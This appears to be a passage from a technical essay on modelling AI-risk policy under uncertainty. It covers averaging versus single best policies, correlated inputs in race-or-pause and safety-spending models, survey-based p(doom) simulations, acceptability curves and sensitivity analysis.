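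Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain the flaw in averaging the best policies from separate model runs. In each run, the imaginary policymaker knows every parameter and chooses the best policy for those values. Only the modeller is uncertain about which values are correct. The average is therefore a forecast of what a government would do if it were about to learn the true values and could wait until then to act.

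Averaging the simple runs gives the right policy only under special conditions. In a two-period climate model, Lemoine and Rudik find that it does so if marginal utility is linear and later policy does not respond to new information in ways the simple runs leave out. Linear marginal utility would mean that people never save more because the future is uncertain. Commonly used utility functions, including Jones's, do not have this property.

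Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, measured the error with a version of DICE in which the policymaker remains uncertain about climate damage. Averaging the policies that were best under each damage assumption gave the wrong size for the effect of uncertainty and could also give the wrong direction. It could also produce contradictory advice, with the recommended share of emissions to cut and the recommended spending on those cuts moving in opposite directions.

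When costs rise faster than the rate of emissions cuts, uncertainty can lower the average cut while raising average spending. Suppose the cost of cutting emissions is proportional to the square of the share cut, and the best policy at the mean inputs is a 50% cut. If the best policies in two equally likely draws are 20% and 70%, the average cut is only 45%. But the average of the squares is 0.265, compared with 0.25 for a 50% cut, so average spending is higher. Lemoine and Rudik describe the published result as a lower rate of cuts with a higher cost. The abstract of the 2013 paper reports the reverse, a higher rate with lower spending, which is hard to reconcile with a cost that rises faster than the rate.

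The error isn't always large. In the 2010 paper, Crost and Traeger found that averaged policies were surprisingly close to the ones chosen under lasting uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. But a modeller can't know whether the error is small without calculating the best single policy.

### The three answers in Jones's spending model

In Jones's 2025 model, the best level of safety spending is 15.8% of GDP at his central input values, while the mean of the best levels across possible inputs is 8.1%. For a society that has to choose a single level before it learns the inputs, the best choice is about 10.6%. Jones does not report this last figure, but his equations and distributions imply it.

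These figures use the draft's mixed units, which overvalue a life relative to spending. The second column below measures both in years of consumption.

| | Mixed units | Consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Best level at Jones's central values | 15.8% | 0 |
| Best level at the means of his distributions | 14.4% | 0 |
| Mean of the best levels | 8.1% | about 0.5% |
| Best single level | 10.6% | 0 |

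The first two rows differ mainly because Jones's central value for the time until the risk arrives is 10 years, while his range of 5 to 20 years has a mean of 12.5. Part of the difference between 15.8% and 10.6% therefore comes from choosing the wrong input, like using medians in the race-or-pause example, and the rest comes from curvature.

In the mixed-unit version, the best spending level at the means is too high because using average effectiveness overstates the average benefit of extra spending. At average effectiveness, one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If society already spends 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, another 1% of one year's GDP would then remove 0.23% of the removable risk. Averaged over Jones's whole range for effectiveness, it would remove 0.15%. The average is lower because extra money achieves little when safety measures are weak, and also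 when they are so strong that earlier spending has already removed most of the risk.

The mean of the best levels is too low because it gives every draw the same weight, regardless of how much is at stake. In a third of the draws, the best level is zero, and spending 10.6% wastes at most the equivalent of 12% of income over the period. But if the risk is 2% and fully removable, and the other inputs are at their central values, the best level is about 30%, and spending nothing loses the equivalent of 1.7 times the period's income. The best single level accounts for these differences, so the high-stakes draws raise it.

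The three spending levels differ less in expected welfare than in size. Under the same equations, compared with spending 10.6%, spending 8.1% lowers expected welfare by the equivalent of about half a percent of income over the period, and spending 15.8% lowers it by about 1.7%.

With consistent units, the order changes. The best single level of spending is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 49 cents' worth of expected safety. The mean of the best levels is still positive, because about 15% of draws have a best level above zero and the rest can't offset them, since spending cannot be negative. A reader who saw only the mean might conclude that society should spend half a percent of GDP on AI safety, although on these inputs any fixed level of spending above zero costs more than its expected benefit.

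If the risk ranges from 0 to 10% instead of 0 to 2%, the best single level of spending, calculated with consistent units, is about 4.3% of GDP, compared with 5.9% when every input is set to its mean. The wider range makes substantial spending worthwhile, but uncertainty about the other inputs still reduces the best amount by more than a quarter.

A simulation like Jones's needs only a small change to find the best single policy. For each level of spending, say from 0 to 50% of GDP in steps of half a percentage point, the modeller calculates average welfare over the same set of draws. The modeller then picks the level with the highest average, rather than finding the best level for each draw separately.

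This method assumes that society chooses a policy once and never revises it. Lemoine and Rudik call such a policy "open-loop" and point out that a policymaker can do better by adjusting the policy as information arrives. A government could start with a modest safety budget, learn over two or three years whether the research was lowering the risk, and then expand or cancel the funding. Some early spending could then be worthwhile even if the best fixed level is zero, provided that the spending or the passage of time reveals enough about the risk. Jones's model has only one period, so it cannot measure the value of this flexibility.

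## When the inputs move together

The simulations so far sampled every input independently, so a draw with a high probability of catastrophe was no more likely than any other to have a costly pause. That independence is hard to believe for advanced AI. A system that can design drugs and run laboratories would speed up medicine and economic growth, but it would also do more harm if someone misused it or if its goals were wrong. Benefits and hazards both depend on how capable AI becomes, which nobody knows, so they may well both be high or both be low.

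A negative correlation between benefits and risk is also plausible, because a system that reliably does what people want is both safer and more useful.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a chain of events that contains both links. Doom requires transformative AI to arrive, take over the main decisions in society, and have goals that are either wrong from the start (misaligned) or go wrong later and cannot be corrected (non-corrigible). Very fast growth that benefits people also requires this arrival and takeover, but with goals that are right and stay right.

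If every step has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 19% and the probability of abundance is 6%. Raising the chance of a takeover to 100% doubles both. Lowering the chance of misalignment to 10%, with every other step still at 50%, cuts doom to 14% and raises abundance to 11%. Uncertainty about how far AI will go therefore makes benefits and hazards positively correlated, while uncertainty about alignment makes them negatively correlated.

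A single probability of doom doesn't show this difference. In another of the paper's illustrative scenarios, AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of failing at each of the last two steps. The chance of doom is then 15%, not far from 19%, but the chance of abundance is 65%.

### Which correlations change the expected gain

Covariance measures how far two inputs move together. It is the average product of their distances from their means, and it appears in the expected value of a product but not of a difference:

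E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E[X − Y] = E[X] − E[Y]

The net gain from pausing is p × r × W − k. Covariance between any two of p, r and W changes the expected gain, but covariance with k does not, because the formula subtracts k. In models that divide by an input or put it in an exponent, covariance with that input can also change the expected gain.

When two inputs are lognormal, a correlation of ρ between their logarithms multiplies the mean of their product by exp(ρ × σ₁ × σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are their log standard deviations. A correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of p and r gives a factor of exp(−0.5 × 1.1 × 0.6), or 0.72. This lowers the expected benefit of a pause from 2.48 years of consumption to 1.78, below the expected cost of 2.27.

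| Correlated inputs | Correlation | Expected net gain from pausing | Draws favouring a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.21 | 33% |
| p and k | +0.8 | +0.21 | 27% |
| p and k | −0.8 | +0.21 | 36% |
| p and W | +0.8 | +0.96 | 35% |
| p and W | −0.8 | −0.36 | 30% |
| p and r | +0.5 | +1.18 | 35% |
| p and r | −0.5 | −0.49 | 29% |

These figures do not cap p and r at 1. Doing so would lower the gains by less than 0.1 years.

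When p and k rise together, pauses tend to have larger drawbacks in the draws where there is more risk to remove, so fewer draws favour pausing. They also tend to have smaller drawbacks where there is little risk to remove, so the average loss in the draws that favour racing falls from 1.6 years to 1.1. This smaller loss offsets the drop in the number of draws that favour pausing.

A positive correlation between p and W means people have more to lose in the worlds where AI is dangerous. With Jones's utility function and relative risk aversion of γ = 2, extra wealth adds little to the value of a year of life, so a large rise in W would have to come mainly from longer lives.

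The correlation between p and r is the most important of the three, because a value of about −0.14 is enough to change the recommendation from pause to race. The correlation is likely to be negative if the risk is high because alignment is hard, since a few years of extra research would then solve less of the problem. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes a similar possibility as an assumption in its model of regulation, where harms can become harder to mitigate as the technology scales up. The correlation could instead be positive if the risk is high because companies are cutting corners to stay ahead, since a pause might then remove much of the risk.

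Averaging p and r separately can reverse a model's recommendation. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, alignment is hard, and p and r are both 10%. In the other, alignment is easy, p is 1% and r is 40%. If W is 180 and k is 2, the net gain from pausing is −0.2 in the hard world and −1.3 in the easy one, so racing is better in both. But a modeller who used the average p of 5.5% and the average r of 25% would get a net gain of +0.5 and recommend a pause.

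### When growth itself raises the hazard

Growiec and Prettner also study a case where growth causes the danger, through side effects such as pollution, new weapons or people's loss of control over their lives. The yearly hazard of extinction is:

hazard = ε × log C

C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and ε is the strength of the link between consumption and the hazard. If consumption grows at 30% a year, the hazard rises by 0.3 × ε every year, and extinction is eventually certain. The baseline is a world where AI does not take over, consumption grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk. In a variant, the hazard rises towards a ceiling.

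The table shows the most risk that a planner would accept, at 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%.

| γ | One-off risk at takeover | Strength of the link, ε | Expected survival at that ε | Ceiling on the yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% | 0.0048 | 14 years | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.00087 | 52 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 0.000004 | 1,100 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 0.00000002 | 18,000 years | 0.00004% |

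The survival times are not in the paper but follow from its equations. So do the last two values of ε, which the authors' numerical search could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that at a γ of 1.5 AI should never be developed if it carries this kind of risk. (One passage gives the one-off risk at that γ as 0.0028%, but the paper's table and discussion both give 0.28%.)

Faster growth raises both consumption and the hazard. When γ is 1, the benefit of the extra consumption outweighs the harm from the extra hazard, so a planner would reject AI with an ε of 0.0005 if it brought 10% growth but accept it if it brought 20%.

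The steep fall in acceptable risk between a γ of 1 and a γ of 1.5 also comes from the high starting level of consumption in the model. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks like a figure in dollars a year rather than a multiple of subsistence. At that level, with a γ of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility. Growth can add only the remaining 0.5%, so it justifies very little risk of extinction.

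As a result, raising γ in this model also raises the value of a year of life. Jones avoids this by adjusting a constant so that a year of life is always worth six times yearly consumption. The same adjustment to the one-off risk gives very different answers:

| γ | Implied worth of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable one-off risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
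| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

With the adjustment, the planner would also accept a constant hazard of about 0.5% a year at a γ of 1.5, instead of less than 0.01%. Higher risk aversion still makes the planner more cautious, but most of the apparent effect comes from a value of life far above what people's behaviour suggests. The variant with a ceiling is also a weaker test of growth-driven risk, because the hazard starts at about 90% of the ceiling and growth can hardly raise it.

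The paper's main policy conclusion is that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Its calculations for γ = 1 are less exposed to the problem, since a year of life is then worth 11 years of consumption. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year. This is equivalent to reaching each level of consumption about seven years later, because consumption that grows at 30% a year rises eightfold in that time.

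### When more productive technology does more damage

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about growth. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage in each is proportional to the technology's productivity. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

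If the damage exceeds the technology's output, faster growth eventually calls for slower adoption. Suppose the damage is twice the output, so each sector stuck with the technology has a net loss equal to that output every year. With the paper's discount rate of 4%, the present value of the loss is 1/(0.04 − g) times its first-year size, where g is the technology's growth rate. The multiple is 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. Faster growth also makes waiting less costly, because more of the technology's total benefit lies in the distant future.

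In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20% and damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%. If the damage is smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. Any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

The result depends on the assumption that damage rises in proportion to productivity. The paper argues, for example, that a better language model can produce more convincing disinformation, but it does not estimate the relationship. It also assumes that people are risk-neutral and that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. If early use reveals problems that waiting would not, adopting the technology faster in a few sectors could be more cautious.

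### The climate beta

Climate economists have faced the same question about growth and damage. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) measures the link with beta, a number borrowed from finance. A project's beta is the percentage by which its benefit rises when total consumption is 1% higher. A project with a positive beta brings the most benefit when people are rich, while one with a negative beta works like insurance because it brings the most benefit when they are poor.

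The sign of the beta for cutting emissions depends on what is uncertain:

- If economic growth is uncertain, faster growth brings more consumption, more emissions and more warming. Cutting emissions is then worth most when people are rich. If damage rises with the square of warming and is a small share of output, the beta is about 2.
- If the damage from a given amount of warming is uncertain, high damage makes people poorer and emission cuts more valuable. At damage of 5% of output, the beta is about −19.

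Dietz and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by running 50,000 draws of DICE, the climate-economy model that Crost and Traeger adapted, with ten uncertain inputs. They estimated the beta for each future date by comparing the benefit at that date of removing one unit of emissions in 2015 with consumption across the draws. The beta was positive and close to 1 for horizons of up to about a century, so uncertainty about growth mattered more than uncertainty about the climate.

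The paper sampled all ten inputs independently. The correlation between consumption and damage came from the equations, in which growth causes emissions and emissions cause damage. A modeller who includes the causes of a link may therefore not need to specify any correlations.

A positive beta has two effects on a project's value. It raises the discount rate, because the benefits come when people need them less. With a safe return of 1.6% and a risk premium of 4.8 percentage points, as in American financial markets, raising beta from 0 to 1 raises the discount rate from 1.6% to 6.4% and cuts the present value of $1,000 in 50 years from about $450 to $45. But a higher beta also makes the expected benefit grow faster with the economy. Dietz and colleagues find that the second effect is larger, so a higher beta makes emission cuts more valuable.

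The same reasoning applies to AI safety, where uncertainty about capability would raise the beta and uncertainty about alignment would lower it. The numbers from DICE do not apply, because the model has no event that ends consumption altogether and its growth uncertainty is based on two centuries of British and American history.

### Putting dependence into a simulation

The simplest method is to specify a rank correlation, which compares the order of the draws instead of their values. It suits skewed inputs because, unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, it stays the same when a modeller rescales an input, for example by taking its logarithm. *Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs* (2026) notes this property for one such measure, Kendall's tau. In the race-or-pause example, the ordinary correlation between p and r cannot go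 below −0.48 even if the highest p always comes with the lowest r, so a correlation of −0.5 is impossible.

To sample p and r with a correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms:

1. Draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Use z₁ for p, and −0.5 × z₁ + √(1 − 0.5²) × z₂ for r.
3. Convert each number to its percentile, and look up the value at that percentile of the input's distribution.

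If z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, p is at its 84th percentile, 9.0%, and r is at its 31st, 14.8%.

This procedure uses a Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. Sklar's theorem guarantees that one exists for any joint distribution F of two inputs:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁ and F₂ are the separate distributions, and C is the copula. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends copulas for AI risk because a modeller can change an input's distribution and its links to other inputs separately.

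Copulas with the same rank correlation can differ greatly at the extremes. Suppose that, of any two draws, the one with the higher p has a 75% chance of also having the higher W. If p is in its top 1%, the chance that W is also in its top 1% is 27% under a Gaussian copula, 59% under a Gumbel copula and 3% under a Clayton copula. Such rare draws contribute a large part of the expected benefit of a pause. *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013) compares Gaussian and Clayton copulas with the same rank correlation and concludes that a single measure of association is not enough.

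Correlations also have to be consistent with each other. If p has a correlation of 0.8 with W and −0.8 with r, then W and r cannot be uncorrelated. Software may reject an inconsistent set or adjust it without warning.

Modelling a shared cause avoids inconsistent correlations. In each draw, the modeller samples how capable AI becomes and lets that value influence all the other inputs. Suppose p, W and k then have correlations of 0.8 with each other, and r has a correlation of −0.5 with each of them. The expected net gain is then −0.15. A modeller who entered only the correlations of p with W and r would get +0.05, because the model would omit the negative correlation between r and W.

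Scenarios are a cruder version of the same idea. The modeller describes a few worlds, such as one where alignment is hard and one where it is easy, chooses a full set of inputs for each, and samples among them. Experts may find it easier to say what else would be true if alignment were hard than to state a correlation. Dependence also makes it harder to rank the inputs by importance, because part of an input's apparent effect may come from another input that moves with it. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (2017) addresses this problem.

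### When the correlation is unknown

Modellers often assume that inputs are independent, but this is as specific an assumption as any other correlation. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, warns that it can give weight to implausible combinations of inputs and understate the range of outcomes. He proposes calculating the lowest and highest results that any form of dependence allows. The modeller divides the inputs' ranges into cells and finds the model's lowest and highest output in each cell. The modeller then searches for the ways of spreading probability over the cells that give the most extreme results, while keeping each input's own distribution unchanged.

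In the race-or-pause example, if only the link between p and r is unknown, the expected net gain can range from −1.0 to +2.3 years of consumption. If p, r and W are independent but their product can depend on k in any way, the expected gain stays at +0.21, but the share of draws favouring a pause can range from 8% to 61%.

Bounds this wide include dependence that nobody believes in, such as a risk that is always easiest to remove when it is highest. Partial knowledge can narrow them. A modeller who is sure that r never tends to be higher when p is higher can rule out positive correlations, which lowers the upper limit from +2.3 to about +0.2. It is often more useful to calculate a switching value, the correlation at which the preferred option changes. In the example, pausing has the higher expected value unless the correlation between p and r is below about −0.14, or the one between p and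 W is below −0.27. Experts who cannot estimate either correlation may still be able to say whether a harder alignment problem would make a pause noticeably less effective.

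## Share of draws or expected value

Modellers usually summarise a simulation with its mean or with the share of draws that favour each policy, and the two can support opposite recommendations. In the race-or-pause example with independent inputs, pausing is better in only 33% of draws, but its mean net gain is 0.19 years of consumption. Pausing gains an average of 4.0 years in the draws that favour it and loses an average of 1.6 in the others. Weighted by share of draws, the gains come to 1.30 years and the losses to 1.11, a difference of 0.19.

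With average gains and losses of this size, a pause has the higher expected value if it is better in more than about 29% of draws. The threshold would be 50% only if the average gain and the average loss were equal.

In 33% of draws, the fall in risk is worth more than the pause costs. This differs from the chance that a pause prevents a catastrophe, which is p × r and averages 1.3%. In most of the draws where a pause is worth its cost, no catastrophe would have happened even without the pause.

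### Why a chain of steps gives a low median

The gap between the two summaries is often large when a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, as with the four layers of protection described earlier. If each layer's chance of failure is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that all four fail has a mean of 6.25% and a median of 2.5%, and 70% of draws are below the mean.

A low value for one step lowers the product much more than a high value can raise it. If every step starts at 50%, raising one to 100% doubles the product, but lowering one to 1% divides it by 50. Most draws contain at least one fairly low step, so most products are small. The top 10% of draws, all with products above 17%, contribute 46% of the mean, while the 70% of draws below the mean contribute only 20%.

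If the modeller uses this product as p in the race-or-pause example and keeps the other inputs at their central values, a pause is better in 33% of draws and has a mean net gain of +0.25. These figures resemble the earlier ones by coincidence, but the mechanism is the same.

### A survey-based simulation of AI risk

*Dissolving AI Risk*, the 2022 forum essay with a headline risk of 1.6%, applies this reasoning to real forecasts. It was an entry in a prize contest for arguments that would change the view of the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. The essay adapts a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI permanently disempowers humanity only if every step occurs. Its author asked readers of three online forums for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had occurred. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 called themselves experts.

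| Step, given that advanced AI exists | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower almost everyone permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
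| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The third step is there because the contest asked about AI that escapes human control, not AI that people misuse.

The author then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were above 50%. The author concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

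The geometric mean of the odds across the simulated worlds was 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean, which an expected-value decision uses, was about 9.7%. In the race-or-pause example, with the other inputs at their central values, the net gain from pausing is −1.4 years at 1.6% and +1.5 years at 9.7%. Fewer than half of the simulated worlds have a risk above the switching value of 5.6%, so racing is better in most worlds even though pausing has the higher expected value. The choice of mean also mattered in the contest, because the Future Fund treated estimates below 7% as a major change to its view, and only the geometric mean is below 7%.

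The simulation itself hardly changed the expected risk, although the essay presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of including uncertainty. The program sampled the steps independently, so the expected risk is the product of their arithmetic means. A reader asked for that product, and it was 9.7%, the same as the simulated mean. The 18.7% figure is higher because the table's averages are geometric means of odds, which give great weight to answers close to 100%. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising the simulated worlds with a geometric mean.

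### What the readers objected to

A bet that one reader described illustrates the objection to the geometric mean. You win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, it is worth $5 on average. But the geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, so you would refuse the bet if you relied on it.

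The author replied that any single average hides the distribution, which is what matters. His analogy was a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If a builder reveals that houses wired by a certain bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others have a 1% risk, the owner should find out who did the wiring. This is a good reason to investigate, but the average risk is still the right number for an owner who has to buy insurance before finding out.

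The method came from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of other civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained 10 billion other civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. The uncertain quantity in that problem is the number of civilisations, and the question is how likely it is to be zero, whereas the uncertain quantity in the AI model is already a probability. As another reader pointed out, if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%, the average of the two.

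Another problem is that the share of low-risk worlds depends on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. One reader gave three ways to split the same 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn. In the table, that chance is p in the race-or-pause example, and the other inputs are at their central values.

| Possible values of p | Worlds with p under 3% | Draws favouring a pause | Mean net gain |
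|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | none | 100% | +1.6 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 50% | 50% | +1.6 |
| 0.1% nine times in ten, otherwise 99.1% | 90% | 10% | +1.6 |

The mean is the same in every row, but the share of draws favouring a pause ranges from 10% to 100%. A share is meaningful only if the modeller can say what distinguishes one world from another, such as whether alignment turns out to be hard. The essay's worlds are random mixtures of different people's answers, so no such fact distinguishes them.

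Mixing the answers also assumes that a person who is optimistic about one step is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. A reader imagined two forecasters, one who gives every step a 10% chance and one who gives every step 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average risk is 2.6%.

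The author checked for this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The arithmetic mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. He considered a change of this size tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. For a cost-benefit model the change is large, because the net gain from pausing rises from 1.5 years to 4.2 years.

The headline figure also depends on a few very low answers. When the author removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. He acknowledged that almost everyone in the survey had put the overall risk above 1.6%.

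Other readers objected to the structure of the model. A chain in which everything must go wrong tends to produce low risk estimates, and people estimating a later step often answer too low because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A model in which several safeguards must all hold tends to produce high estimates. If humanity survives only when four safeguards all hold, and each one's chance of holding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the mean risk is 93.75% and 70% of draws are above it. The author tested a version with four steps instead of six, which produced fewer extremely low risks but a similar geometric mean. He agreed that a full treatment of structure would need another essay, and he limited his conclusion to one kind of catastrophe.

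### Acceptability curves and the frontier

Health economists have a standard way to show the share of draws and the expected value together. A new treatment often costs more than the old one and does more good, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the health service will pay for a unit of health, written λ. Its net benefit is:

net benefit = λ × extra health − extra cost

A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve shows the share of draws in which net benefit is positive for each value of λ, the amount a decision-maker would pay for one unit of effect. Fenwick and Byford (2005), in *A guide to cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, use the example of a trial of psychological therapy for people with schizophrenia who misuse drugs or alcohol. The therapy saved money in 693 of 1,000 random resamples of the trial data, so its curve starts at 69.3% when λ is zero. The curve reaches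 70% at £20 per point on a scale of daily functioning and 90% at £655. Fenwick and Byford warn that such a curve should not generally be used to decide whether to adopt a treatment.

The curve counts draws without measuring how much is at stake in each, so it cannot settle that question. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, therefore proposed adding a frontier, which they considered more relevant to decisions. For each λ, the frontier shows the share of draws in which the option with the highest expected net benefit is best.

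The race-or-pause formula has the same form as the net benefit. The fall in risk, p × r, corresponds to the health gain, k to the cost, and W to λ. The table treats W as a chosen price and samples only p, r and k.

| W, in years of consumption | Draws favouring a pause | Mean net gain from pausing | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | −1.6 | race, best in 92% |
| 100 | 19% | −1.0 | race, best in 81% |
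| 180 | 32% | +0.1 | pause, best in 32% |
| 250 | 42% | +1.0 | pause, best in 42% |
| 333 | 50% | +2.1 | pause, best in 50% |
| 500 | 62% | +4.2 | pause, best in 62% |

The frontier changes from race to pause when W is about 174 years, where its height drops from 69% to 31%. Pausing wins a majority of draws only once W reaches 333 years. If a life is worth between about $10 million and $19 million, a government that follows the expected value will pause, while one that follows the majority of draws will race.

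The curve for a pause rises to 100% in this example because r is never negative. Curves do not have to start at zero, end at 100% or rise throughout, as Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004) show in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*. If a pause increased the risk in a tenth of draws, for example by letting a less careful country take the lead, its curve could not rise above 90%, however highly people valued their lives.

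Shares become harder to interpret when there are many options. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (Wolff, Qendri and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of 108 ways to monitor lung cancer patients, which were so similar that each had only a low chance of being the best. A model of AI policy would have the same problem if it compared pauses of 10, 11 and 12 months with a race. The pauses would split their share of the draws, and racing could have the largest share even if each pause would beat it when only those two options were compared.

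### The case for looking beyond the mean

A decision-maker might be averse to risk. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sendi, Matter-Walstra and Schwenkglenks, 2021) notes that risk-neutral decision-makers need only the expected costs and effects, but that a health service with a fixed budget may also want to avoid bad results. The paper divides each treatment's expected net benefit by the typical size of its shortfalls. The ranking of treatments depends heavily on the level from which shortfalls are measured. In the paper's breast cancer example, adding the drug palbociclib to standard treatment costs about 301,000 Swiss francs per extra year of healthy life. If each treatment's shortfalls are measured from its own average, the standard treatment is always preferable. If both are measured from the standard treatment's average, the combination becomes preferable once a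 healthy year is worth more than 363,000 francs. A third choice of reference levels lowers that threshold to about 210,000 francs.

For AI, risk aversion can support either policy. Someone who most wants to avoid extinction will lean towards a pause, which works like insurance, while someone more worried about an unnecessary pause will lean towards a race. The model already includes ordinary risk aversion through γ and the value people put on their lives, so an extra penalty for uncertainty needs a separate justification.

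Regret is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best policy in the same draw. The regret from racing is at least 6.9 years of consumption per person in one draw in 20. The corresponding figure for pausing is 3.5 years. A decision-maker who wants to limit large regrets would therefore pause, although pausing is the wrong choice in two thirds of draws.

Giving less weight to high values of p favours racing. The recommendation depends on the roughly 2.7% of draws in which p exceeds 25%. Capping p at 25% reduces the mean net gain to zero, and capping it at 20% makes it slightly negative. Someone who thinks the lognormal distribution gives too much weight to high values has good reason not to rely on the mean of +0.19. But using the share of draws instead is a poor remedy, because it ignores the size of every gain and loss, including those that nobody doubts. It is better to change the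 distribution of p and explain why.

Political legitimacy is harder to put into a formula. A government may struggle to defend a costly pause if its own model gives a two-in-three chance that racing is better. But voters accept some policies that will probably prove unnecessary, such as flood defences built for a once-in-a-century storm. A pause may be harder to defend than flood defences, because nobody could tell afterwards which draw had been closest to the truth.

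### The case for the mean

Fenwick and colleagues summarise the usual argument in health economics. If the aim is to get the most health from a limited budget, expected value should determine which treatment to adopt now. Uncertainty still matters for deciding whether more research would be worth its cost.

Part of this argument does not apply to AI. A health service makes thousands of decisions, so its lucky and unlucky choices tend to balance out. A society makes only a few decisions about whether to risk extinction, and it cannot recover from the worst result.

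Another argument applies even to a single decision. Choosing by the share of draws can fail to identify any best policy. Suppose three draws are equally likely and have these net benefits:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Short pause | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Long pause | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Racing beats the short pause in two draws out of three, the short pause beats the long pause in two out of three, and the long pause beats racing in two out of three. A government that followed the majority of draws could keep switching among the three policies. The expected value always gives a consistent ranking, which here is a three-way tie.

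The mean is therefore the better basis for the recommendation if the decision-maker believes the input distributions. The share of draws can still indicate how much doubt there is, but it cannot justify a policy alone. Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP on AI safety is justified in most scenarios is also about a share, so it cannot justify that spending alone.

### What to print

Wolff and colleagues compared nine ways to present uncertain results and concluded that decision-makers often need both the probability that each option is best and the average loss from choosing it. For the race-or-pause example, a full summary would contain the following figures, in years of consumption per person.

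| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean net gain from pausing | +0.19 |
| Median | −0.8 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | −3.5 to +6.9 |
| Share of draws favouring a pause | 33% |
| If society pauses: chance that racing was better, and average loss when it was | 67%, 1.6 years |
| If society races: chance that pausing was better, and average loss when it was | 33%, 4.0 years |
| Upper limit on p below which the mean favours racing | about 25% |

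Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its average size gives the expected loss, which is 1.11 years for pausing and 1.30 for racing. The policy with the lowest expected loss always has the highest expected value. The decision is close, because pausing is better by only 0.19 years and its expected loss is almost six times that.

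## Which inputs matter most

The choice between racing and pausing is close enough that better evidence about one input could change the recommendation, so it matters which input researchers study first. A tornado chart ranks the inputs p, k, r and W, but it varies each one alone while holding the others at their central values. Two other methods use the whole simulation. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the spread of the results among the inputs, and value-of-information analysis estimates how much a decision-maker would gain by learning an input's true value before choosing a policy. In the example, all three methods rank p first, but their rankings of the other inputs differ.

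### Sobol indices

Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, give each input's share of it. Every input x has two indices, where y is the model's result and V is the variance:

first-order index = V[E(y | x)] / V(y)

total index = E[V(y | all inputs except x)] / V(y)

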